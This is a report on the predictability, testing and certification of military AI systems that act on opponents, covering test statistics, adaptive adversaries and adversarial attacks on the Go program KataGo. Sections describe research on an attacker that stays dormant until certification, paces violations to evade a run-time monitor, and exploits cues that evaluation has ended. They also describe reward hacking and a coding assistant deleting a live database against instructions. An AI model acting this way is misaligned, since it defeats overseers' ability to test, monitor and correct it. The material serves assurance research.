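# Predictability and assurance of AI systems that act on adversaries in military operations

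## What predictability means when an AI system acts on an opponent

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from searching regulations to steering a munition onto a moving vehicle. The predictability of such a system is how well people can anticipate its performance, its particular actions and their effects. Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Both are harder to achieve in adversarial use than in back-office use. In adversarial use, the system's own output acts on an opponent through force, jamming, cyber operations or manoeuvre. Back-office use covers administration, logistics and maintenance, and has no direct effect on an opponent. Decision-support systems, which inform or recommend military decisions that a person then takes, fall between the two.

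Two systems with the same error rate can differ in how much harm their errors cause and whether an opponent can exploit them. For example, a system that forecasts how many fuel pumps a helicopter squadron will need next month and a target classifier, software that labels vehicles in a drone's camera picture as enemy armour or something else, might each be wrong 5 per cent of the time. When the forecaster errs, the squadron has spare pumps or a helicopter stands idle for a week, and somebody corrects the order after the next stock count. Demand for pumps does not adapt to exploit the forecaster's errors, but an opponent who discovers that the classifier misses tanks under a certain kind of netting will hang that netting on every tank. If the classifier labels a tractor as armour, a weapon may be launched at it before anyone can correct the error.

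An error rate is an average over a particular mix of cases. Suppose the classifier fails on tanks covered with netting and on nothing else, and one test image in twenty showed such a tank. The error rate is then 5 per cent in the test but close to 100 per cent against an army that covers its tanks with netting, even though the software is unchanged. An adaptive adversary, meaning an opponent who observes a system and changes behaviour to defeat it, chooses the mix of cases the system faces.

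Even without an opponent, systems with the same average performance can differ in how predictable their failures are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six self-driving systems that have the same expected validity (roughly, the same average quality of outcome), 62.5 per cent, but different patterns of failure. If a car fails only in fog, its owner can leave it at home on foggy days, but if it fails just as often with no pattern that anyone can find, the owner can't tell when to avoid using it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured a related difference in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. They ran every task several times, took the share of successes *p* on each task, and averaged (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds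 on half the tasks and always fails on the other half scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0, although both succeed 50 per cent of the time.

### What there is to predict

Reliability is how consistently a system performs its task under stated conditions. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, define it similarly as functioning as intended for a given time in a given environment. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change or someone tries to make the system fail. Predictability differs from both. A sensor that fails whenever there is fog is not robust, but its failure is predictable, so a commander who knows about it can plan around it.

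The term "predictability" has been central to the diplomatic talks on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Yet UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, still saw "significant ambiguity" in the term when it announced a study of the problem in *Mystery Machines* (2020). That study, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), separates three senses. A drone that circles over a road, looking for armoured vehicles to dive on, can illustrate them.

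The first sense is consistency of technical performance, that is, whether the drone finds armour in the field as often as it did in tests. The second is anticipation of particular actions, such as whether it will dive on the second vehicle in this column or fly on. A steady 95 per cent success rate is not enough to predict that. The third is anticipation of effects, which depend on much besides the drone, such as who is standing next to the vehicle and what the enemy does afterwards. An ordinary test score bears mainly on the first sense. The law of war depends heavily on the other two because, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, the user of an autonomous weapon judges the legality of an attack before switching the weapon on, and that judgement has to stay valid until the attack is over. A 2019 paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) for the UN talks attributed the unpredictable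 consequences of these weapons to the user's uncertainty about the specific target and the timing of the attack.

Understandability concerns *why* a system does what it does. Holland Michel pairs it with predictability, holding that AI should do what people expect and for intelligible reasons. A system can have one property without the other. A missile that homes on radar emissions follows a rule anyone can grasp, but the person who launches it may not know which radar will be transmitting when it arrives. A neural network whose workings nobody can explain may behave the same way in ten thousand trials. Understanding matters most in situations that nobody has tested, because a person who knows why a system succeeded before has some basis for predicting what it will do there.

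A system's correct actions can also be surprising. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) measure predictability by how well a person can tell in advance what a system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. A drone that correctly finds a tank where its commander expected none has still surprised the commander. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success. This is useful to measure, but a user may still have no idea what a well-calibrated agent will do next.

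Predictability comes in degrees. The ICRC has called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, but Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues reply in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no obvious line separates predictable weapons from unpredictable ones. They add that a machine's unpredictability has bounds, because its hardware and software limit what it can do. They also argue that a highly unpredictable component may be acceptable under some conditions if its actual impact is negligible.

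People can tighten those bounds by limiting a system's task, environment, area and duration of operation. In *Autonomy, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the ICRC observes that all autonomous systems are unpredictable to a degree because their environment triggers them, but that such limits make the consequences easier to foresee. These limits define the system's operating envelope, which is the places, times, targets and conditions in which it is approved to act. One way to enforce them is a run-time monitor, a separate mechanism that tracks the system in use and can restrict, stop or replace its actions.

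Testing and evaluation means collecting evidence about a system's behaviour and judging it against stated criteria. An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims about the system to the evidence for them. Certification is the decision that the system has passed assessment and may be used. How much testing certification requires depends on what the system is for.

### From the office to the engagement

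The label "military AI" does not help here. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, surveyed the systems it covers and concluded that objections to one often do not apply to another. For example, a face-recognition service may misidentify some ethnic groups more than others, while software that summarises intercepted radio speech may flag a harmless regional expression as suspect. Assuming that one system's good record applies to another seems at least as dangerous, because an armed force that has used "AI" successfully in its depots for five years has learned next to nothing about how "AI" will behave in a missile.

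The uses below are in order from the least to the most direct effect on an opponent. The examples come from Wood and colleagues, except the Patriot air-defence system, which Blanchard and Bruun discuss.

| Use | Example | What the output does | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | GAMECHANGER, a search tool for US Defense Department policies | Points a clerk to a document | Back office |
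| Logistics | PANDA, a US Air Force maintenance tool | Flags a part for repair | Back office |
| Intelligence analysis | Primer's software for intercepted radio traffic | Gives an analyst a translated summary | Decision support |
| Target recommendation | Lavender, an Israeli database that ranks people by inferred threat | Puts a name before an officer | Decision support |
| Terminal guidance | TAF Drones' "last mile" module, made in Ukraine | Steers a drone to its target after the radio link fails | Adversarial |
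| Autonomous engagement | Patriot in "auto-fire" mode | Engages a target that the system has selected | Adversarial |

The steps in the table order uses of AI, so a single product can sit on more than one step. The Patriot leaves the decision to engage to its operator in manual mode but not in auto-fire mode. A support tool can also move down the table with no change to its software. Blanchard and Bruun warn that under time pressure, and with automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence speaks against it), an officer may end up passively approving recommendations, so that the tool in effect works as an autonomous weapon. Experiments on operators could test whether human review prevents this. Terminal guidance is also hard to classify. A person has often picked the target already, so many drones that use it are not autonomous weapons in the full sense, but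 in the last stretch of flight the software's output acts directly on an opponent.

Unpredictability also does not simply rise from row to row. Some fixed defensive weapons engage targets automatically, yet they have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer designs. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives several reasons. The weapon stays in one place, so the user knows roughly where force will fall. The user is beside it and can switch it off when the surroundings change, and its target profile is simple. If any of these conditions is missing, the behaviour of a weapon with the same degree of autonomy is harder to foresee.

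Moving an AI system closer to acting on an opponent changes how much its errors matter, how often it errs, how long anyone has to catch an error, and whether people learn of it afterwards. Wood and colleagues write in a footnote that an intelligence tool and a target recommender may make identical mistakes of identical severity, and that the problem differs in scale only because the outputs differ in significance. HCSS's *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025), from a strategic studies centre in The Hague, takes a similar line on generative AI. It says that the technology's brittleness may matter little in some military applications but calls for careful consideration in weapons and the decision support that goes with them. The footnote is right for a fixed set of errors, but the errors seldom stay the same when the use changes.

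### What changes along the scale

The pump forecaster works on flight hours and repair records that its own side produces, but the target classifier works on whatever the opponent puts in front of the camera. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, note that until recently hardly anyone in the debate on autonomous weapons treated deliberate exploitation of AI weaknesses as a serious possibility. Opponents can also interfere with office systems. Developers train language models largely on text from the public internet, and Wood and colleagues point out that an opponent can plant material there to corrupt the models. The remaining difference is that an opponent who tampers with an email assistant may never learn whether it worked, whereas one who tries a decoy on a drone can watch where the drone goes.

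When an AI system acts on an opponent, people have less time to notice and correct an error. Blanchard and Bruun describe the path from error to harm as indirect in decision support, because a person must first believe a false identification and then act on it. The path is direct in an autonomous weapon, which will attack a civilian it mistakes for a combatant unless something stops it. Faster recommendations reduce this difference because they lead to more attacks before better information about the targets arrives. Rabanser and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about civilian software. An agent that gets nine in ten tasks right, with no pattern to its failures, can be a good assistant because a user checks its work before it takes effect, but it may still be unfit to work alone.

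Actions also differ in whether they can be reversed. A depot can send pumps back, and an analyst can withdraw a report if nobody has acted on it yet, but nobody can undo a detonation. Systems other than weapons can also make irreversible mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database against instructions, though a company can protect itself against such a loss by keeping a backup.

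When a system acts on an opponent, more of the harm from its errors also falls outside the organisation that chose it. In the back office, that organisation bears most of the harm and has both the motive and the means to complain. A squadron short of pumps, for example, can ring the depot. Blanchard and colleagues list who and what is exposed to an autonomous weapon: civilians near the operation, friendly troops who have no part in controlling the weapon, support personnel, power plants and even groundwater. Most of those affected have no way to report errors to the developer, so the most serious errors are among the least likely to be corrected.

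Realistic data become scarcer, though how scarce is open to argument. UNIDIR (2021), summarising Holland Michel's later study *Known Unknowns*, explains that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to develop and test it, and that armed conflict makes each of these harder to achieve. Wood and colleagues illustrate how limited a training set can be with the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile advertised as having more than 800,000 training images. They calculate that these would make a little over nine hours of film at 24 frames a second, or under four hours at 60. Running time is the wrong measure, however, because the images need to include the vehicles, weather and disguises that the missile will meet, and 800,000 well-chosen stills could show far more variety than a thousand hours of video of one test range.

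Ukraine shows that the shortage of data can ease a great deal for an army already at war. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European policy institute cep, reports that Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov confirmed in March 2026 that real battlefield data are used to train the targeting models in Delta, the country's command-and-control platform. But these data come from one war against one opponent, who keeps changing equipment and tactics. Back-office data also have gaps. Wood and colleagues describe survivor bias in maintenance data. When an aircraft is lost in a catastrophic failure, its records are often lost too, so the software has the least data on the worst cases.

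Identical copies of an AI system can fail together. Suppose a hundred drones each have a 5 per cent chance of falling for a decoy. If their classifiers err independently, about five drones will be fooled, and almost never more than a dozen. If all hundred run the same software and see the decoy in the same way, the average is still five, but there is a 95 per cent chance that none is fooled and a 5 per cent chance that all are. Real drones approach from different angles, so their errors will be neither wholly independent nor wholly shared, though an opponent has good reason to look for the shared ones. Blanchard and colleagues raise a related danger, that one malfunction sets off a chain of unintended engagements. A maintenance model that serves a whole fleet also has shared errors, but they show up over weeks in a warehouse.

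### How learned systems come to behave unexpectedly

Older automation follows rules written by a programmer. In machine learning, developers instead choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes those numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score. Nobody specifies what the system should do in a case unlike the examples, but it still produces an output, which may look as reliable as any other.

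Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Snow, a new camera or a worn lens can cause it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a 2025 position paper, warns both of targets misclassified under unfamiliar conditions and of performance that decays over time. In war, people's deliberate actions also cause shifts. Wood and colleagues note that a maintenance schedule learned from past operations can fail when an enemy forces a new way of fighting, or when commanders expect to lose certain vehicles soon and give them only basic care. The enemy in this example causes a shift without targeting the maintenance software, but an enemy who does target a system can keep trying different shifts until one makes it fail.

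Engineers can foresee that fog or netting will cause trouble for an autonomous system, and can test for both, but they cannot list every such condition in advance or say when the next one will turn up. In UNIDIR's announcement of *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Taken literally, "unforeseeable" is too strong, and the study's title is more accurate.

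Changes to the system itself also make its behaviour harder to predict. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, notes that every software fix and new feature can alter a complex system's behaviour in ways that only further testing reveals. A system that keeps learning in the field changes even without an update. This adaptation may well keep it useful against a changing enemy, but it also means that earlier test results describe a slightly different system.

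A badly specified objective causes another kind of problem, even when training works exactly as designed. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, often over millions of simulated games, and the training procedure strengthens whatever raises a numerical reward. The reward stands in for what the designers want, and a system trained this way will find gaps in a carelessly written one. Suppose the designers reward an air-defence system for each drone it destroys but forget to penalise it for each missile it fires. It may learn to fire all its missiles at cheap decoys and still score highly. The US defence research agency DARPA has used this tendency deliberately. Wood and colleagues recount that its Gamebreaker programme set AI to find imbalances and exploit the rules in commercial games such as *StarCraft II*, in the hope of finding strategies that human commanders had overlooked.

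Wood and colleagues remark that the unpredictability of such systems is part of their appeal. A commander wants to be able to predict what the system will do but doesn't want the opponent to. A simple, fixed rule is easier for both to predict, while a strategy that surprises the enemy may also surprise the staff who deployed it.

An AI system's results can vary even when the task stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on web research and customer-service tasks, running each task five times. The models often succeeded on one run and failed on the next, even though the researchers set the "temperature", which controls deliberate randomness, to zero where a model allowed it. This is partly because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order can depend on how busy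 the server is. If two candidate words are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can decide between them, and everything after that word may change. Greater capability did not reliably make models more consistent, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The tests involved no attackers or weapons, and the finding applies to some systems more than others. A planning tool built on a large language model and running on shared servers will probably vary between runs, whereas a small image classifier on a dedicated chip can give the same output for the same picture every time.

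The remaining cause is interaction. A system that behaves well alone may become less predictable when other systems' outputs become its inputs. In a swarm, each drone reacts to its neighbours, so a small difference at the start can grow into a different attack. Wood and colleagues expect the joint behaviour of drones that have learned to cooperate to be largely opaque to the people in charge. A 2017 UNIDIR paper describes a similar problem with cyber operations and autonomous physical weapons, whose interaction can multiply complexity and open new vulnerabilities. On a battlefield, some of the other systems belong to the enemy, whose designers do not share specifications, and neither side can rehearse against the real opponent beforehand.

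## What the mathematics of testing can promise against an opponent who adapts

Testers who want to show that a system rarely fails run it many times and count the failures. Suppose a drone that dives on armoured vehicles completes 299 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 299 clean runs would be 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5 per cent. The testers can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 per cent, they need 2,995 clean runs. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean runs is about 3/*n*.

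The 95 per cent describes the test procedure, which would pass a drone with a 1 per cent failure rate about once in twenty attempts. It is not the probability that this drone is good enough, which also depends on how drones of its kind usually turn out. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess drug harms, warns that zero observed events do not rule out a harm and advises reviewers to check how thorough the detection methods were. Weapons tests can miss faults too. If the drone recognises tanks on the range by the fresh tracks leading up to them, every run still counts as a success.

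Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the numbers for safety tests of language models, where each trial is a prompt. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 trials without a failure, and 1 in 100,000 takes nearly 300,000. The largest of the eight public test suites in the study has 2,100 prompts, though seven of the eight are large enough to rule out a rate of 1 per cent. A prompt costs almost nothing, but a live run of a one-way drone uses up the drone, so weapons testers can run far fewer trials.

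A rule that allows no failures also rejects good systems. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of 299 clean runs. Running more trials and allowing some failures makes this less likely. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems for a defined domain of use, sets the number of test cases by limiting both the chance of passing a bad system and the chance of failing a good one. A test of about 1,950 runs that allows up to 12 failures would still reject 95 per cent of drones that fail 1 per cent of the time, and would pass the better drone about four times in five.

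All these figures assume that the trials are independent. Twenty-five runs over the same field on the same morning share light, ground and target vehicles, so the later runs add little information. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials in a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With *m* = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Twelve such mornings give 300 runs, but these are equivalent to only about 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to roughly 3.4 per cent.

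### When use does not resemble the test

The bound also assumes that the cases in use come from the same mix as the cases in the test. Kaur shows that without some such link the bound guarantees nothing about performance in use, because all the failures may lie among inputs that are rare in the tests but common in use, like the tanks under netting in the previous section.

Weapons often fall short of their test results even when no enemy is working against them. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of US defence systems, reliability estimates from operational tests tend to be considerably lower than those from late developmental tests, even though a weapon's own side designs and runs both.

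If testers know how the mix of conditions in use will differ from the mix in testing, they can correct for it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* sorts test cases into classes and re-weights the results by how often each class should occur in use. Suppose the drone fails in 1 per cent of clear-weather runs and 10 per cent of foggy ones, and one test run in ten was foggy. The average failure rate in testing is then 1.9 per cent, and the corrected rate for a campaign with fog half the time is 5.5 per cent. This works if the drone meets fog only by chance. An opponent who learns that the drone does badly in fog will move armour on foggy days, and the relevant rate is then 10 per cent, the rate in the worst class that the opponent can arrange.

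Bounding the worst class takes many runs because every class needs its own trials. With 20 classes, 299 failure-free runs in each make 5,980. Twenty separate bounds also give twenty chances of being wrong, so 95 per cent confidence in all of them at once takes 597 runs per class, or 11,940 altogether. Testers can also only bound the classes they have thought of. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a way to certify AI systems under risk regulation. Before any technical work starts, the authority would set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it must hold. If the method's statistical assumptions fail over the full range, one fallback is to certify a narrower part and flag the rest as uncertified. Because an opponent has every reason to lure a weapon out of the certified part, this only helps if something keeps the weapon inside it.

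An opponent can raise a system's failure rate far above the rate measured in testing. At a natural failure rate of 0.1 per cent, 10,000 engagements produce about 10 failures. If an opponent finds a way to trigger the failure, can try it in a fifth of engagements, and succeeds half the time, 2,000 attempts cause 1,000 failures, and the other engagements produce about 8 natural ones. The failure rate is then about 10 per cent, a hundred times the tested figure, even though the test measured the natural rate accurately. Cutting the natural rate to a tenth of its value would prevent about 7 of these 1,008 failures, while halving the share of engagements the opponent can reach would prevent about 500. Testers cannot estimate that share, or the opponent's success rate, from 2,995 clean runs in which nobody was trying to cause a failure.

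To learn how a system holds up against an opponent who adapts, testers have to attack it themselves, which is called red-teaming. In Kaur's analysis, a failed red-teaming campaign can be strong evidence of safety if the same campaign would probably have beaten a weak system and would seldom beat a sound one. If it would beat 90 per cent of weak systems and 10 per cent of sound ones, to use illustrative figures, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is sound by nine. A passive test to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent needs about 4,400 trials without a failure to shift the odds that far. But if the attackers would beat 85 per cent of sound systems as well as 90 per cent of weak ones, even five failed campaigns together are weaker evidence than the single failure in the first example.

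A red-team campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt is guided by the last. Somebody also has to measure the team's 90 per cent detection rate by having the team attack a system already known to be weak. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such reference systems but almost never report the result. Even a red team whose detection rate has been measured well only stands in for the enemy, who may have more time and better ideas.

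### An adversary who waits for the certificate

Even a red team as good as the enemy would stop work when testing ends. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves a limit on every assessment that ends with testing.

In Singh's model, an evaluator runs a system through a series of trials, each of which either shows a failure or does not, and issues a certificate once the record is good enough. The evaluator can adapt the test and make private random choices, but can judge the system only by its behavior. An adversary has a way to interfere with the system and can leave that interference switched off. The adversary can tell when the evaluator issues the certificate and still has access afterwards. Nobody inspects the later uses or withdraws the certificate.

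The adversary's best plan is to do nothing until the evaluator issues the certificate and to interfere from then on. Until the adversary interferes, everything the evaluator can observe has the same probabilities as it would with no adversary. This has to hold for the order and pattern of results as well as for the average failure rate. The evaluator decides using only those observations and perhaps some private random choices, so the certificate is exactly as likely with a dormant adversary as with none, however long or clever the test is.

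Four quantities then determine the damage:

- *H* is the number of uninspected uses that the certificate permits.
- *v* is the probability that a use fails when the adversary interferes.
- *p* is the probability that a use fails when nobody interferes.
- γ (gamma) is the highest probability with which the evaluator may refuse a certificate to an unattacked system.

The system gets its certificate with probability at least 1 − γ. After that, each use fails with probability *v* instead of *p*, which adds *v* − *p* expected failures per use. The adversary can therefore cause, on average, at least

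*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − γ)

extra failures. With *H* = 1,000, *v* = 0.9, *p* = 0.02 and γ = 0.05, this is 1,000 × 0.88 × 0.95 = 836. Without the adversary, the same uses would produce about 19 failures.

The formula does not include the number of trials in the assessment. The evaluator can lower the result only by refusing certificates to more good systems, and even refusing half of them would leave the adversary 440 extra failures. The formula gives what an adversary who satisfies the conditions could achieve. It is not a forecast, because most systems may never face such an adversary.

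Tighter testing supports a stronger statement about how the system behaved during the assessment, but it requires many more trials. In one of Singh's simulated robot tasks, the event that counts as a failure has a reference rate of 45 per cent. Suppose an evaluator wants to certify a system at that rate 95 per cent of the time, and a system at 46 per cent no more than 0.625 per cent of the time. This takes at least 22,942 trials on average, and the experiment had 40. The number of trials grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates, so for a gap of 20 percentage points the minimum is only 56. An adversary that stayed dormant through all 22,942 trials could still cause as many extra failures in a given number of later uses as it could after a shorter test.

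Singh tried the waiting strategy in two kinds of simulation. In one, language models planned the movements of robots that share a workspace, and a plan counted as a failure if it brought the robots too close together. The system received its certificate after three trials, the interference began soon afterwards, and 34 of the 36 remaining scored trials were failures. Three trials were enough because the test only had to exclude a failure rate of 88 per cent, a setting that Singh calls diagnostic and does not propose as a safety threshold. In a second simulated workspace, a similar strategy made little difference, with 14 failures in 31 trials with the interference on and 3 in 8 with it off.

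The other experiment is better controlled. A software agent that carries out simulated banking tasks passed all 48 assessments. Singh then continued each assessment twice with the same four tasks, once with interference and once without. The agent broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks with interference and in none of the 191 it completed without interference. The remaining task timed out. Even if it counts as a violation, the interference caused 1.98 extra violations per four tasks, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.67 to 2.29. The formula gives almost the same number, 2, when *H* = 4, *v* = 0.5, *p* = 0 and every system is certified.

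### Keeping watch after approval

The theorem assumes that nobody can withdraw the certificate, so a natural response is to keep monitoring the system and withdraw the certificate if failures mount. Singh analyses a monitor that compares the running count of failures with the counts expected under a reference failure rate and under a range of higher rates. When the higher rates together fit the record 20 times better than the reference rate, the system stops permanently. If the system is not attacked and its failure rate stays at or below the reference rate, the chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment is at most 5 per cent.

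Against an attacker, the monitor limits the number of failures in excess of the reference rate. This excess can grow only roughly with the square root of *H*, instead of with *H* itself. In the example with 1,000 uses and a reference rate of 2 per cent, Singh's formula gives a maximum excess of about 106 failures, compared with 836 for a certificate that nobody can withdraw. The limit holds even if the adversary can read the monitor. Causing failures at the full rate would trip the monitor almost at once, so the worst case is an adversary who spaces them out.

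Singh also ran the monitor live on the banking agent, in 48 sets of matched runs with 24 tasks each. The attacker was a language model that knew the monitor's exact rule and saw its current reading. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 attacked runs and raised no alarm in 48 runs without interference. Violations fell from 12.00 per run without a monitor to 3.81 with one, but much of this drop came from the agent completing fewer tasks, an average of 12.21 instead of 24. Violations per completed task fell from 0.50 to 0.31, as the attacker held back to avoid an alarm.

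A weapon is harder to protect in this way. The monitor reacts to failures only after they happen, and Singh accepts that when the first failure is irreversible, detecting it afterwards cannot replace a trusted constraint on the action itself. The monitor also needs a correct count of failures, which is hard to get on a battlefield, where a drone strike on the wrong vehicle may go unreported. Short deployments leave it little time to work, and when Singh replayed it on the recorded four-task runs, it cut violations only from 2.00 to 1.56. A one-way drone attacks once, so the monitor would have to count failures across all drones of that type, and a hundred launched in the same hour may all arrive before any failure is counted.

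In war, shutting a system down after too many failures carries its own risk. An enemy who knows that enough failures will ground a weapon can try to cause them. If a bank's system stops, staff can finish the remaining tasks by hand, but an air-defence battery that shuts itself down may be doing what the attacker hoped for.

### How well the theorem fits a battlefield

In some respects an enemy fits the theorem better than Singh's own examples do. Singh's adversary has access to the system during the assessment and has to hold back. An enemy usually has no access to the test range, so the tests record an unattacked system without the enemy having to conceal anything. The enemy also doesn't need to see a certificate, because a weapon's appearance over the front line suggests that someone has approved it.

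An attacking model may be able to exploit even unreliable signs that an assessment has ended. In a further experiment, Singh gave the model only a hint before each task about whether the assessment was still running. When the hints were right four times in five, the model caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when they were random. This result is less certain than the others because some outcomes are missing. If every missing outcome had gone against the finding, the difference would shrink to 0.28, which chance could explain.

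The figure of 836 fits less well because it assumes a *v* of 0.9 over a thousand uses, which means an enemy who can interfere in nearly every engagement and nearly always succeeds. The opponent described earlier reaches a fifth of engagements and succeeds in half of those, so *v* is about 0.1. With a natural failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the formula gives 95 extra failures per thousand uses, on top of the roughly one that an unopposed system would have. That is far below 836 but would still invalidate any claim based on the test.

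Approval isn't permanent in practice either, because armed forces withdraw weapons, patch software and change tactics. If a force needs 100 uses to notice the enemy's trick and block it, *H* is 100 and the 836 extra failures fall to 84. How much the enemy gains then depends mostly on how quickly the force learns of failures and how soon the enemy finds another trick, and no test before fielding measures either.

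In the theorem, the adversary starts using the trick as soon as the certificate is issued, because using it carries no penalty. A real enemy may reveal the trick by using it. *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) models this choice for resources such as cracked codes, spies and new weapons, which a government can use now at the risk of revealing them or save for a more important occasion. Suppose each use has an even chance of exposing the trick. An enemy who uses it in a skirmish worth 1 point loses an expected 50 points in a later battle worth 100, so a patient enemy waits. There will then be fewer early failures than the formula predicts, but a year without failures in minor operations will be weak evidence of safety, and a monitor that counts failures will have none to count until the major battle.

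### Predictable limits and unpredictable moves

Inspectors can also make their checks unpredictable. If an enemy interferes for 3 days out of 30 and inspectors check the system at 10 random moments, they miss the interference with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. If they followed a fixed timetable that the enemy knew, they could miss it every time. Random timing can be the best strategy when both sides are active, but it doesn't help against an adversary who stays dormant throughout.

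A small game shows why. A drone can approach its target from the north or the south, and the enemy has one gun to place. The table gives the drone's chance of getting through.

| | Gun in the north | Gun in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Drone comes from the north | 20% | 80% |
| Drone comes from the south | 60% | 40% |

If every drone comes from the south, the enemy will notice and put the gun there, and 40 per cent will get through. If every drone comes from the north, only 20 per cent will. Suppose instead that each drone draws lots and comes from the north one time in four. With the gun in the north, the chance of getting through is ¼ × 20 + ¾ × 60 = 50 per cent. With the gun in the south, it is ¼ × 80 + ¾ × 40 = 50 per cent. The enemy gains nothing by learning the odds, so only the individual draw has to stay secret. No other strategy guarantees the drones more, because the enemy can hold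 them to 50 per cent by tossing a coin to place the gun. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game with two players, opposed interests and a finite number of choices has such a solution.

The commander in this game can predict the success rate but not the next drone's approach. In this sense, Wood and colleagues are right that unpredictability is part of the appeal of these systems. But not every erratic system has this advantage. If a software quirk sends drones north half the time, the enemy can put the gun in the north and 40 per cent of the drones will get through, which is no better than always flying south. There is no reason to expect a learned system's unexplained variation to settle at the right odds, and the enemy may find a pattern in it before the system's own side does.

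Random moves also require more testing, because each permitted move needs its own evidence. If the drones' approach is chosen at random on each flight, testers need about 1,200 flights to collect 299 from the north. They need only 598 if they set the approach themselves and test each one 299 times.

The commander does need to know in advance that every move the system might randomly choose is acceptable. Suppose the northern approach crosses a town. Ruling it out lowers the success rate from 50 to 40 per cent, because the enemy will work out the limit and move the gun south. The commander can calculate this loss beforehand and decide whether to accept it. If the commander accepts it, no drone will cross the town, whatever else the enemy or the software does. If there were several southern routes, the drones could still choose among them at random. A limit lowers the success rate more when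 it depends on something the enemy can move. For example, if drones may never strike within 100 metres of a bus, the enemy can park a bus beside every gun.

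## Laboratory attacks on trained AI systems

Researchers have tested whether an opponent can find and exploit weaknesses in a system that almost never fails in ordinary use. The most thorough tests have used the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. Go should favour the machine, because programs have outplayed the best humans for years, the rules limit what an opponent can do, and every training game is already a contest against a player trying to win.

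### The Go experiments

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the experiments began, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. The search goes deeper with more "visits", or steps of look-ahead, per move. At 4,096 visits KataGo was already much stronger than any human.

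In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could see KataGo's network output for any position, but not its weights. The adversary started from random play, played against stronger and stronger versions of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.

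The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary led KataGo to pass while behind on points. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

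They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found a different attack. It led KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The adversary won 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The adversary played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it.

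The adversary did poorly against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. But one of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and learned to use the ring himself. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players used the same method against several other leading programs. A person who understood the weakness could exploit it in a new program more easily than the adversary that had discovered it.

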